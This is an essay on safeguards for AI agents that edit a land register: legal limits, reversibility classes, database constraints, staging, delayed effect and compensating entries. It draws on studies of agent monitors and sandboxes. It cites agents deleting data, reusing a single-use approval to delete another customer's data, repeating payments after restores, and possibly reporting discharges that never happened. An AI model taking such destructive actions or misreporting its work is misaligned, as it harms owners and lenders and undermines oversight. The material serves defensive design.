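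A registry that uses a second model to check the first should give both models applications that staff know to be false and count how many get past both, rather than multiply the two error rates to estimate the risk. It should also give the second model separate evidence. For a mortgage discharge, that could be the loan balance taken directly from the lender's ledger, which would let the second model catch the first model's misreading of a letter even if it would have misread the letter too.

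### What agents do better than clerks

Agents don't get tired. If the program running the agent starts a new session for each application, the agent handles its 800th discharge of the day the same way as its first. If it handles them all in one long session, a rule may drop out of the text the model receives.

Consistent errors are also easier to find. If one faulty rule caused 9,600 wrong entries, and each entry records the version of the rule in force, a single search can list them all. A program could post the compensating entries the same day. Scattered errors by 240 clerks would take far longer to trace. Anyone who had already bought a house or made a loan relying on a wrong entry would still need the transaction legally reversed.

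The program that runs the agent can log every request the agent makes and every result it receives. It can also reject any correction that doesn't include a reason. Inspectors often found that reasons were missing from corrections at the US Social Security Administration.

The program running the agent should write the log, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The agent should not be able to change the log.

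Someone also has to review the log. If an agent makes 9,600 entries in eight hours and each takes four tool requests, the log gains 38,400 records. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents produce material faster than people can review it, that reviewers stop paying close attention, and that long reliance on automation erodes the skills they need.

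Software can search those records for a reviewer, but a registry may have to build some of the tools itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it.

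## Deciding which changes an agent may make

Before a registry asks whether an agent can make a change safely, it has to know whether the law lets anyone but its own staff make it. In England and Wales, section 100 of the Land Registration Act 2002 (*Part 10 Land registry*) lets the registrar delegate any function to an authorised member of the land registry. The members are the registrar and the staff the registrar appoints, so an AI agent can't be one.

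HM Land Registry already completes 29% of applications automatically, presumably on the basis that the software is a tool and the registrar makes the change. This reasoning works well for software that follows fixed rules, because an official decided beforehand what it would do, but it is less convincing for an agent, which chooses its actions as it goes. The safest course is to limit an agent to changes that involve no discretion once the facts are clear. Staff would still decide whether an entry is superfluous or an objection groundless. According to ELRA's *Status of the Land Registrar in each country*, caseworkers already refer uncertain cases to the registry's lawyers, and the Chief Land Registrar is ultimately responsible for registration.

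### Outsiders who may change the register

Schedule 5 of the *Land Registration Act 2002* also lets the registrar use a contract, called a network access agreement, to authorise people outside the registry to change the register. The plan was for lawyers to update the register at the moment their clients signed. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* (2002) suggest different levels of access for estate agents, lenders and conveyancers.

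*The Land Registration (Network Access) Rules 2008* (2008) set three levels of access: read-only access, permission to sign documents, and full access to carry out transactions. A firm that wants full access needs a solicitor or similarly qualified lawyer to make or supervise its applications. It must also meet the registry's security requirements and normally needs professional insurance.

An AI agent could not enter into such an agreement. It couldn't be one of the firm's nominated users either, since HM Land Registry's *Notice 13* (2018) describes a user as an individual. A firm might still have an agent prepare applications under a solicitor's supervision, but the rules don't specify how close that supervision must be.

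The agreements would need faster remedies if agents worked under them. When a firm breaks its agreement, the registrar can give it at least ten business days to fix the breach. An agent clearing the example register's daily intake would make 40,000 entries in that time. The registrar can also suspend a user to protect the network, and can end the agreement immediately after a serious breach. A program would have to trigger an agent's suspension, because a person might take hours to notice the problem.

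This precedent is mostly legal, because nobody built the system it was meant for. The Law Commission's *Updating the Land Registration Act 2002* (2016) records that the registry put electronic conveyancing on hold in 2011. Legal Futures' *Law Commission considers incentivising conveyancers to detect fraud* lists concerns about fraud, timing and take-up among the reasons. Firms with full access now use the network to submit applications, which the registry then processes.

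Electronic discharge is a better practical model. When a borrower repays, the lender's computer sends a message to the registry's computer, which runs checks and usually cancels the mortgage entry at once. Nationwide's *Electronic discharges* explains that a lender can discharge only its own mortgages, or those of lenders that have authorised it. Before joining the system, a lender must match its mortgage records with the registry's. If another application is pending on the title, the cancellation waits. HM Land Registry's *Notice 7* (2013) adds that the message must discharge the whole mortgage.

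Electronic discharge also protects the lender, which would be harmed by a wrong discharge, because the lender sends the message itself, using its own loan records. If an agent at the registry instead reads a letter and concludes that the borrower has repaid, the lender may not find out until the mortgage has been discharged. A registry could keep this protection by having its agent discharge a mortgage only when a matching message has arrived from the lender's system.

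### Automated decisions and responsibility for errors

UK data-protection law has special rules for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person and involve no meaningful human participation. A transfer of ownership clearly has a legal effect, and a clerk who has three seconds to approve each entry hardly takes a meaningful part in the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decision-making, and the new version took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the rules, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026). Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that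 the rules are stricter for special category data. This category includes health information, so the stricter rules matter to some civil registries.

A right of challenge helps someone whose loan application a program has rejected, because the lender can reconsider. It does less for an owner whose house has already passed to a new buyer. Data-protection law covers only individuals, so a company such as a bank can't rely on it if it loses a mortgage.

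The EU AI Act's heaviest duties are for "high-risk" systems and don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the areas covered. The Act does not name land registers as a high-risk area, but an agent might still qualify because of its other tasks or who runs it. For example, courts keep the land register in some countries, and the Act also covers some uses by judicial authorities.

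Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A Greek registry that used an agent would therefore have to help its staff understand it now, while the high-risk duties, if they applied, would start in a year.

In the United States, FINRA (2025), the industry body that oversees broker-dealers, discusses AI agents in its oversight report for 2026. It asks firms to consider four matters:

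- how to monitor which systems an agent can reach and how it handles data
- where a person should oversee it
- how to track its actions and decisions
- how to restrict what it can do

The report creates no new legal duties. FINRA's existing rules, including the requirement that each firm have a supervisory system suited to its business, apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA also suggests recording which version of a model a firm used and when, which would help a registry trace wrong entries. The law firm Debevoise stresses in *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that firms remain responsible for decisions influenced by AI.

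| Rules | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|
| Land registration law in England and Wales | The registry compensates for a qualifying loss, even if nobody was at fault |
| Network access agreements | The registry compensates, then recovers the money from the firm if the firm was negligent or broke the agreement |
| UK data-protection law | The organisation that decides how and why to use the personal data, normally the registry |
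| EU AI Act | The provider and the organisation using the system, each for its own duties |
| FINRA's rules | The broker-dealer |

The AI Act does not specify who compensates a lender for a lost mortgage. A registry that runs its own agent has no outside firm to recover money from, unless its supplier has agreed by contract to reimburse it. The registry should settle this before the agent goes live, because suppliers will probably resist unlimited liability for property losses.

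### Four reversibility classes

The law determines which changes a registry may delegate to an agent. The registry can then choose among them by sorting operations into four reversibility classes, based on how fully someone could undo a mistake.

| Class | How far a change can be undone | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undone with no one affected | A draft entry that no outsider can see |
| 2 | Undone by a compensating entry | A change of contact address, if the registry has sent nothing important to the wrong address |
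| 3 | The data can be restored, but others may have gained rights | A mortgage discharge, a transfer of ownership, a title closure |
| 4 | Not undoable | Erasing the only copy of a title's earlier editions or of a deed |

None of the example register's four applications is in class 1 once the entry is live. Title closure is in class 3 if the registry keeps the closed title's entries, and in class 4 if its software erases them.

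An operation's class can change after the entry is made. In the invented case, the mistaken discharge moved from class 2 to class 3 when the buyer paid for the house. A registry should therefore classify an operation by the worst class it could reach before staff would normally notice a mistake. If lenders checked their mortgages only once a month, a discharge would belong in class 3 from the start.

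The register can also show when a change is riskier than usual. A pending application or a recent official search often means that someone is about to buy the property or lend against it. The database could block an agent from discharging a mortgage on such a title and send the case to staff.

The same classes apply to other registers. A payment sent to the wrong account is in class 2 while the bank can still cancel it, and in class 3 once it is final. None of the example register's applications requires a class 4 operation, so its agent should not be able to perform one.

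### Why an address change can cost someone their land

Changing a contact address seems the obvious job to give an agent first, since it makes up most of the example register's work and transfers nothing to anyone. HM Land Registry also asks for little more than the owner's name and the new address when a firm makes this change under Notice 13. To change the owner's name or remove a joint owner who has died, the firm must also supply a conveyancer's certificate.

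The registry sends its warnings to the registered owner's contact address. The Law Commission describes how a squatter who has occupied registered land for ten years can apply to become its owner. The registry notifies the registered owner, who can oppose the application. If the owner does, the registry generally rejects it, and the owner has two years to go to court to recover the land.

Suppose an agent types 14 instead of 41 when updating an owner's house number in March. In September, a squatter applies to be registered as the owner of land the owner rarely visits. The notice goes to number 14, where the occupant throws it away. Nobody opposes the application, and the squatter becomes the registered owner. Correcting the address in October takes a moment, but it doesn't return the land. If the squatter met the legal test, the owner may have little ground for getting the land back.

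If the agent got one address in 1,000 wrong, three more owners a day would stop receiving letters, or 750 in a year of 250 working days. Most would never notice, because the registry would have no reason to write to them, but the few who lost something would find out too late to prevent it.

A registry can keep most address changes in class 2 by writing to both the old and new addresses and continuing to use both until the owner confirms the change. It should also block the agent from changing an address while a notice is outstanding. A fraudster may ask for a new address shortly before applying to transfer the property, so the database could require a person to review any transfer that follows a recent address change.

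### Limits that do not depend on the model

A registry can start to enforce these decisions outside the model by giving each task its own credential. The credential for address changes would allow the agent only to read a title and add a new address. If the agent misread a letter in the address-change queue as a request to discharge a mortgage, the database would reject the attempted discharge.

No task credential should include permission to delete or overwrite. In an append-only register, the agent doesn't need either permission, because it records a discharge by adding an entry. Withholding these permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but it wouldn't stop an agent from recording a false discharge, because that is also an addition.

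The settings in an agent's own software are a poor substitute. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) worked out who could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, in three coding agents. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing but leaves the shell available, so it could bring about the same 537 outcomes on its own as in its normal mode. The planning mode of another agent, Gemini CLI, removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

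The study also found that extra agents often receive the same powers as the agent that starts them. A registry that adds a "checking agent" therefore gains a second possible source of wrong entries, unless the database requires both agents to take part in each change.

The database, or a program in front of it, should also limit how fast the agent writes. The example register receives 800 discharges a day, so a limit of 120 an hour would let the agent finish them in under seven hours. If the agent went wrong for ten minutes, it could discharge 20 mortgages instead of 200, which would put £3.6 million of security at risk instead of £36 million. The limit has to apply to all the agent's sessions combined, or ten sessions could make 1,200 discharges an hour.

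Limiting the number of changes is simpler still. If the database requires every entry to name an open application and accepts only one entry per application, the agent can't make more discharges than the registry has received applications.

### Rules held in the database

That requirement is an example of a constraint, a rule that the database checks before it accepts a change from anyone. For a mortgage discharge, the constraints could follow the limits on electronic discharges. The database would refuse the entry unless:

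- the mortgage is active and belongs to the title named in the application
- the applicant is the registered lender or its authorised representative
- the discharge covers the whole mortgage
- no earlier application on the title is pending

*Land Registration and the Trusted Intermediary* (Beck, Alderson and colleagues) sets out four general conditions for accepting a change to a land register. The application must identify exactly what it changes, the holder of the right must consent, the person granting the change must have the power to grant it, and the recipient must have the legal capacity to receive it. A database can check the first condition and much of the third from its own entries. It can record that someone consented, but it can't determine whether the consent was genuine. It also can't determine whether a borrower has repaid unless the lender supplies that information.

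Some changes also depend on one another. When someone sells a mortgaged house to a buyer who needs a loan, the old lender won't discharge its mortgage until it receives the money. The new lender won't pay until it has security, which the buyer can't give before owning the house. Beck and colleagues recommend that if one change in such a sequence fails, all of them fail. Separate credentials make this harder, because one agent could complete the transfer while another is still waiting to process the discharge. The database therefore has to hold the linked changes and accept or reject them together.

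Most databases can enforce simple constraints, such as requiring a reference number to be unique within one table. Rules that compare several tables usually need triggers, which are programs that run whenever the data changes. Even triggers can fail when two changes arrive at once. Two sessions might each find no competing transfer of a house and then register different buyers, unless the database makes one session wait for the other.

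In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (October 2026), Kalumin and Deshpande tested whether models would supply such checks themselves. They designed a small database for a teaching platform, along with six rules that the database did not enforce. One rule limited each instructor to five students. Another prohibited two people from sharing an email address, even if one was a student and the other an instructor.

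The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write commands in SQL, the standard database language, for one change under each rule. Each model made five attempts at each change without the rules in its instructions and five with all six rules included, for a total of 60 trials of each kind. The researchers then read and classified the commands.

| What the command did | Rules not given | Rules given |
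|---|---|---|
| Made the change with no check | 60 | 4 |
| Checked, and did nothing if the change broke a rule | 0 | 40 |
| Checked, and reported an error if the change broke a rule | 0 | 15 |
| Empty response | 0 | 1 |

The results in the first column are unsurprising, since a model can't be expected to enforce a limit of five students that it hasn't been told about. But an agent given access to an old register could easily lack such information too, because many of the registry's rules may exist only in the software its caseworkers use.

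The results were more worrying when the rules were given. In two-thirds of the trials, the command would have skipped a forbidden change without reporting an error. The data would be safe, but the agent might tell a lender that it had discharged a mortgage when the entry was still there. Many of the checks could also fail if changes were made simultaneously. Only one response used the general solution, which is to make the database treat simultaneous changes as if they happened one after another, and to retry any that conflict. Another locked seven of the eight tables to add a single row, which would have held up everyone else's work.

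The experiment was small, and the models, unlike many agents, could not run their commands and correct them. More capable models would probably do better. But a registry doesn't need every command to contain the right check if the database makes the check itself and returns a clear error.

### Widening access in stages

Once the limits are in place, the registry can test how well the agent works within them. The Law Gazette reported that HM Land Registry introduced electronic discharges gradually, starting with a pilot by two lenders, Abbey National and Nationwide. An agent needs a longer trial because its behaviour is harder to predict than a fixed program's.

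The trial can begin with past cases. The agent processes old applications on a copy of the register as it stood when each one arrived, with no connection to the live system. Staff then compare its entries with the original decisions. The set should include applications that staff rejected and entries that they later had to correct, because an agent that approved everything would score well on a set of approvals. When the agent and the original caseworker disagree, someone has to find out which was right.

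Next, the agent proposes entries for new applications, and staff make them. This tests the agent on current letters and forms that the archive may not contain. Staff should decide some of the cases before they see the agent's proposal, because a confident but wrong proposal can lead a caseworker to make the same mistake. The registry can also use those cases to measure its staff's error rate in the same way as the agent's.

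The agent can then begin making live changes in class 2, for address changes on titles with no pending application or notice. Discharges could follow, at first only for one or two lenders whose records match the registry's. Transfers would come much later. If the supplier replaces the model or staff rewrite its instructions, the registry should return the agent to replay, because the earlier results came from a different system.

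### How much a clean test proves

If the agent handles 3,000 test discharges without wrongly removing a mortgage, its true error rate could still be above zero, because rare errors may not have come up. If the agent makes an error with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate consistent with the test at 95% confidence. That rate is close to 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

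For 3,000 cases, the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At 800 discharges a day, the agent could wrongly remove 0.8 mortgages a day, or 200 in a year of 250 working days. If each mortgage secures £180,000, those removals would affect £36 million of secured debt a year. The true figure may be far lower, but the test can't show this.

A single error in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 1.3 errors a day. If the registry then corrected the agent's instructions, it would need 3,000 new cases for the retest, because it would have adjusted the agent to fit the old ones.

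The agent would have to complete 600,000 cases without an error to bring the limit down to one wrong discharge a year. That is three years of the example register's discharges. A registry with a good archive could replay that many cases, but it would have to know the right answer to each, and three-year-old letters may not resemble the ones arriving now.

The calculation also assumes that the test cases are representative. If all 3,000 came from one lender, the result would be weak evidence about another lender's letters. Repeating the same 300 cases ten times would not count as 3,000 cases.

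Even a representative sample may contain few difficult cases. Suppose one application in 100 asks for a discharge that the registry should refuse. A sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of these. If the agent refused all 30, it could still be accepting up to about 10% of such applications. The registry should therefore add a separate test with 3,000 realistic false applications. If the agent accepted none, it could still be accepting up to about 0.1% of them. At eight false applications a day, that is up to about two wrong discharges a year. The registry would still need the representative sample, because the agent could also remove the wrong mortgage when handling a genuine application.

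The time needed to collect 3,000 new cases varies greatly between the example register's operations.

| Application | Working days to receive 3,000 | Errors still possible after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Change of contact address | 1 | 3 a day |
| Mortgage discharge | 4 | 0.8 a day |
| Transfer of ownership | 16 | About 1 a week |
| Title closure | 300 | 2 or 3 a year |

A registry could test an agent on address changes in a day, but testing it on title closures would take more than a year. Automating closures would also save the least work, since there are only ten a day. The example register should leave them to its staff.

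## Making an agent's changes reversible

An agent that passes its tests can still make rare mistakes, but a registry can limit the harm by making each change easy to undo before anyone relies on it. The database holds the change in staging, saves the old version and writes the new one beside it. It also delays the change's effect and, if the change proves wrong, cancels it with a compensating entry.

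The invented case of the mistaken discharge illustrates all of these steps. On 1 June an agent misread a letter about another loan and discharged a £180,000 mortgage. The owner sold the house on 10 June, and the bank noticed on 20 June.

### Holding the change in staging

When the agent submits a request to discharge the mortgage (M55 in the table), the database stores a proposal in a separate staging area and does not change the live entry.

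| Stored in | Row | Recorded | Content | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live register | 1 | 4 May 2019 | M55, £180,000, active | |
| Staging area | P1 | 1 June | Discharge M55 (application A900) | Row 1 |

The last column protects against a change in the register while the proposal waits. Before accepting P1, the database checks that row 1 is still the latest version of M55 and rejects the proposal if it isn't. A check like this could have stopped the deletion at DataTalks.Club, where the list behind a command changed without the founder's knowledge.

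*Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use software tools, sets three conditions for accepting a group of staged changes. The changes must still fit the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the organisation's policy. Any messages to other systems must still be waiting to be sent. The system must be able to restore the data it is about to alter.

Staging delays changes, because everyone else sees the old data until someone accepts the proposal. Proposals can depend on one another. If the agent stages a discharge and then a transfer that relies on it, rejecting the discharge means redoing the transfer. Staging also doesn't stop a false discharge that looks correct to whoever accepts it.

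### Whether an agent notices its own damage

YoloFS, a filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after studying 290 reports of misuse, applies staging to ordinary files. It sits between the agent and the computer's storage. The agent sees its changes as if they had happened, but the original files stay as they were. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and then commits or discards the changes, neither of which the agent can do.

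YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent what the command changed. If the result looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. Going back erases nothing, because YoloFS records each step in an append-only journal. The user can still see what went wrong, and the agent can return to the abandoned version if going back was a mistake.

The researchers tested YoloFS with the coding agent Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a command that was supposed to check code for errors also deleted source files. Some commands were short scripts the agent could read, and others were compiled programs. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any.

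In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and thought they were normal. One script copied a project's source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent thought this was part of deployment. The other two replaced the project's settings. YoloFS still held these changes back, so the original files were safe, but the study did not test whether a user would have rejected them.

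A mistaken discharge looks much more like these three tasks than like the other eight. The agent's job is to discharge mortgages, and the list of changes shows that it has discharged one. An agent that could inspect its own changes might notice that it had closed a title while updating an address. But it would probably not notice that it had discharged the wrong mortgage, because the list would look normal unless it was compared with the lender's records.

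An agent can stage its changes without interrupting the user more often. Zhong and colleagues also gave the agent 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a single file. It completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without, and it needed the user's permission 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. With YoloFS, the user allows or denies access to a particular file or folder, so one answer covers every command that touches it. In a larger programming job, committing more than 100,000 files took only an extra 3.5 seconds.

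### Saving the old version

Once the database accepts the proposal, it takes a snapshot before writing anything. It can copy the whole register or only the rows for this title.

A copy of the whole register is useful when nobody knows how far the damage extends. But if staff restored the 1 June copy on 20 June, they would lose roughly 14 working days of entries, or about 56,000 in the example register.

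A snapshot of one title avoids this problem but can still go out of date. If the registry has recorded the buyer by 20 June, restoring the title as it stood on 1 June would bring back the mortgage but remove the buyer. Staff would have to use the snapshot as evidence and restore only the mortgage.

Snapshots also take up storage, so most systems delete them eventually. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon that saves a file's old contents before an agent edits it. The software can restore the file exactly, but only until the retention period ends and only if the storage returns what it saved. A registry should keep snapshots for longer than it usually takes to discover a mistake, and the agent must not be able to delete them.

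### Keeping every version with its dates

Snapshots can't cover a mistake that someone discovers ten years later. To reverse such a mistake, the register needs an append-only history, which records a discharge as a new row and leaves the earlier rows unchanged.

| Row | Recorded | Takes effect | Mortgage M55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May 2019 | 4 May 2019 | Active |
| 2 | 1 June | 1 June | Discharged (application A900) |

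To find the current position, a program takes the latest row that has come into effect. The date of recording and the date of effect are usually the same, but a registry needs both. The date of recording shows what the buyer's solicitor could have seen on 10 June, which matters in a dispute. The date of effect lets the registry record a change before it applies.

The example register would add a million rows in a year of 250 working days. At two kilobytes each, they would fill two gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Adapting the software costs more, because every program that reads the register has to select the right row.

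The history preserves the old entry, but that entry is no longer in force. Row 2 takes effect on 1 June even if it is false, so the buyer's solicitor still finds no mortgage on 10 June.

### Delaying the effect

The registry can protect the bank by changing one date in row 2, so that the discharge takes effect on 1 July, 30 days after the agent records it. A search then returns a different result.

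| Date of search | Discharge takes effect at once | Discharge takes effect after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Mortgage active | Mortgage active |
| 10 June | No mortgage | Mortgage active, discharge due on 1 July |
| 21 June | No mortgage, and restoring it would harm the buyer | Mortgage active, discharge cancelled |

With the delay, the solicitor learns on 10 June that the bank still has a mortgage and can ask the bank whether the seller has repaid the loan. The buyer doesn't pay the whole price to the seller, and the bank keeps its security.

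A similar delay can protect data. When staff close a title, the database can hide it from ordinary searches at once but erase it only later, or never. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works this way.

A delay is useless if nobody looks for mistakes during it. If the bank had not heard about the discharge or checked the register, the discharge would have taken effect on 1 July.

### How long the delay should be

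The delay has to be longer than the time an affected person, or a reconciliation, would need to find the error and have it stopped:

delay > longest gap between checks + time to investigate + time to stop the change

If lenders compare their mortgages with the register once a month, a wrong discharge could go unnoticed for 23 working days. If the lender then takes five days to investigate and the registry takes two to act, the delay has to be longer than 30 working days. The 30 calendar days in the example contain only about 21 working days, so that delay would be too short, and the bank there was lucky to notice when it did.

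The registry could instead send each lender a daily list of pending discharges to check automatically against its loan accounts. With one working day between checks, three to investigate a mismatch and one to act on it, delaying each discharge by just over five working days would be enough.

| | Monthly check | Daily check |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest delay | Just over 30 working days | Just over 5 working days |
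| Discharges waiting at any time | About 24,000 | About 4,000 |
| Total waiting time for each wrong discharge stopped | About 30,000 working days | About 5,000 working days |

The last row covers the case where one discharge in 1,000 is wrong and lenders catch every wrong one. For each mistake they stop, 999 people who have repaid their loans wait unnecessarily.

Many of these people would hardly notice the delay, because they are staying in their homes. It is more serious for someone who is selling, because the buyer's lender normally wants the old mortgage removed before it relies on its own, and a delay of 30 working days would mean a six-week wait. Delaying a transfer of ownership would also leave the seller as the legal owner until the delay ended.

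The registry can shorten most of these waits by letting the lender confirm a discharge from its own system. The delay exists to protect the lender, so it can end when the lender agrees. Only unconfirmed discharges would wait the full time.

A registry can also use its past corrections to set the delay. For each wrong entry, staff would count the days until the first complaint. If 95% of complaints arrived within 25 working days, a much longer delay would catch few more errors. This figure would be too optimistic, though, because the records leave out errors that nobody has found yet. A registry could check it by adding a few dummy discharges to a lender's list, with its management's consent, and timing how long the lender's staff take to object.

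### The 30-day delay for deleted domain names

Internet domain names have had a delay like this for years. Domain registries record who holds each name, and a holder whose entry disappears can lose a website and an email address. In *Redemption Grace Periods for Deleted Names* (2002), ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, reported a rising number of complaints about names lost through "mistake, inadvertence, or fraud". The existing procedures for correcting such deletions had proved inadequate.

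ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires most registries for generic endings such as .com to keep a deleted domain name for 30 days. During that time, the former holder can get it back through the company that deleted it. The registry must publicly mark the name as in its redemption period and block transfers.

The block on transfers matters as much as the 30 days, because restoring the name takes nothing away from anyone if nobody else can acquire it. The block therefore keeps the deletion in reversibility class 2. A land registry would gain very little from delaying the discharge of a mortgage if a buyer could register free of that mortgage in the meantime.

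The policy also helps the holder notice the problem. The company that manages the registration must send at least two reminders before the name expires, one about a month ahead and one about a week ahead, and normally another within five days after expiry. The name then stops working. ICANN's *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know* describes this disruption as a "last mechanism" for alerting the holder.

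A land registry should send reminders too, but it should not suspend a mortgage to get the bank's attention. Suspension would let a buyer take the house free of the mortgage, which is the harm the delay is meant to prevent. Switching off a website, by comparison, mainly hurts its owner, who then has a reason to act.

A reminder sent after an expired domain name stops working may never reach the holder if their only email address uses that name. ICANN therefore recommends a second address that doesn't depend on the name. Messages from a land registry may also fail to reach an owner if an agent has entered the wrong contact address.

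According to ICANN's summary of the public comments on the proposal, a significant minority of supporters wanted the period to last 45, 60 or even 90 days. Others were already frustrated that names they wanted were still unavailable months or years after expiring. ICANN settled on one period for every name, which is simple to explain. A land registry has better reason to vary the period, because a lender with a daily list can respond much faster than an owner who is abroad.

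### Cancelling the change

When the bank objects on 20 June, staff cancel the discharge with a compensating entry. The register then contains three rows.

| Row | Recorded | Takes effect | Mortgage M55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May 2019 | 4 May 2019 | Active |
| 2 | 1 June | 1 July | Discharged (application A900) |
| 3 | 20 June | 20 June | Row 2 cancelled after the bank's objection |

Row 3 takes effect before the discharge in row 2, so the mortgage never lapses. If the discharge had taken effect immediately, row 3 would have been only a technical reversal.

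The registry should decide in advance which entry reverses each operation, rather than ask the agent to work it out after something goes wrong. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises the earlier system SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the operation that undoes each step. A model that misread the letter could also misread the situation it is meant to repair. For a discharge, a fixed program can cancel row 2 without interpreting anything.

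Some actions cannot be reversed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of sending an email. It also points out that reversing one agent's work is harder when several agents are working at once, because their changes may depend on each other. Suppose one agent wrongly removes a mortgage and a second agent then registers a new lender's mortgage. Restoring the old mortgage raises the question of which lender should be paid first. Before posting a compensating entry, staff therefore need a list of everything that has happened on the title since the mistake, which takes time to prepare and check.

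### Why restoring an agent can repeat its actions

Software for running agents often saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's conversation and working state. After a crash, the software reloads the checkpoint so the agent can continue. Reloading does not undo changes the agent has already made in other systems, such as a payment to a bank.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead to a duplicate payment. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference number and the bank makes the payment. The agent then asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a garbled reply and crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, so its context has no record of the payment. The agent sends the request again with a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a second payment.

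Banks and other services already use reference numbers to recognise repeated requests, but this works only if the repeated request has the same number as the original. An ordinary program can ensure this by assigning a fixed transaction number when the user gives the instruction and storing it outside the checkpoint.

| Event | The agent makes up the number | A program fixes the number |
|---|---|---|
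| First request | Number 7F2: the bank pays $500 | Number P31: the bank pays $500 |
| Crash and restore | The agent loses its record of the payment | The agent loses its record, but the program still has P31 |
| Second request | Number C90: the bank pays another $500 | Number P31: the bank returns the first result and pays nothing |
| Bob receives | $1,000 | $500 |

In the researchers' tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Setting the model to be as predictable as possible doesn't solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its text. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily help either, since it would have no record of the first payment.

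The bank also has to guard against duplicates. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes earlier systems that do this by saving a lasting record of each completed request together with the change itself. If a bank saved the payment first and crashed before saving the request's number, it could still pay twice. The bank should also refuse a request that reuses a number with a different amount or recipient. Two intended payments of $500 to Bob would have different numbers, because the user gave two instructions.

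In the example register, the application number can serve as the transaction number for entries. The database accepts only one entry per application, so an agent that restarts and sends the same discharge again gets an error or the original result. Letters and fee refunds leave the register, so each needs its own transaction number.

Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In a second test, the agent had a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, it had the approval again and could use it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. The server rejected reused approvals once it kept its own list of the approvals that had been used.

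Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. They propose a program, ACRFence, that would use a second model to compare each repeated request with a log, but they have not yet tested an implementation. A fixed number is simpler for a registry and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

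### Holding messages until the work is accepted

Holding a message back is another way to avoid having to recall it. In *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all its connections to the outside pass through a monitor. The monitor releases most actions under fixed rules. It keeps doubtful file changes on a separate copy, with a log of the earlier values, and delays doubtful messages. Meanwhile, the agent continues with a stand-in reply. A second model or a person later decides whether to release or discard the held changes and messages.

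If the monitor discards a change, the agent's context still contains the stand-in reply, so the monitor has to tell the agent that the action never happened. Otherwise an agent in a registry might write to a lender to confirm a discharge that was never recorded.

The monitor adds only about two milliseconds to each file operation and just over one to each message. The bigger problem is that later steps may depend on a held action. In tests of open-ended tasks that included planted malicious instructions, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, but those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The tests used simulated tools, so the losses in a real registry could differ. An agent that needs a real reply, such as a lender's loan balance, can't use a stand-in, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

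L3M puts less emphasis on holding changes back and more on sorting actions by how far it can undo them. It uses four levels:

- read-only, for actions that change nothing
- reversible, for changes that the software can fully restore
- agent-reversible, for changes that the software can restore on the agent's side although outsiders may already have seen them
- irreversible

The software determines how reversible a tool is from what the tool can do, and it won't start if a tool is labeled as more reversible than its functions allow. By default, a second model reviews irreversible actions. If the agent and the reviewer can't agree, a person decides.

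L3M lets an agent take an irreversible action without review if a person has limited its reach in advance, for instance by listing the websites it may contact. A registry shouldn't copy this exception. An agent allowed to discharge only one lender's mortgages would have limited reach, but a wrong discharge could still cost that lender £180,000. L3M also gives each tool a fixed level, whereas a discharge becomes harder to reverse when somebody buys the house.

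| System | Changes to files | Messages to other systems |
|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Held until the user commits them | Outside its scope |
| KAIROS | Doubtful changes held on a copy | Doubtful messages held, or decided before sending |
| L3M | Made at once, with the old contents saved | Sent at once within approved limits, otherwise reviewed |

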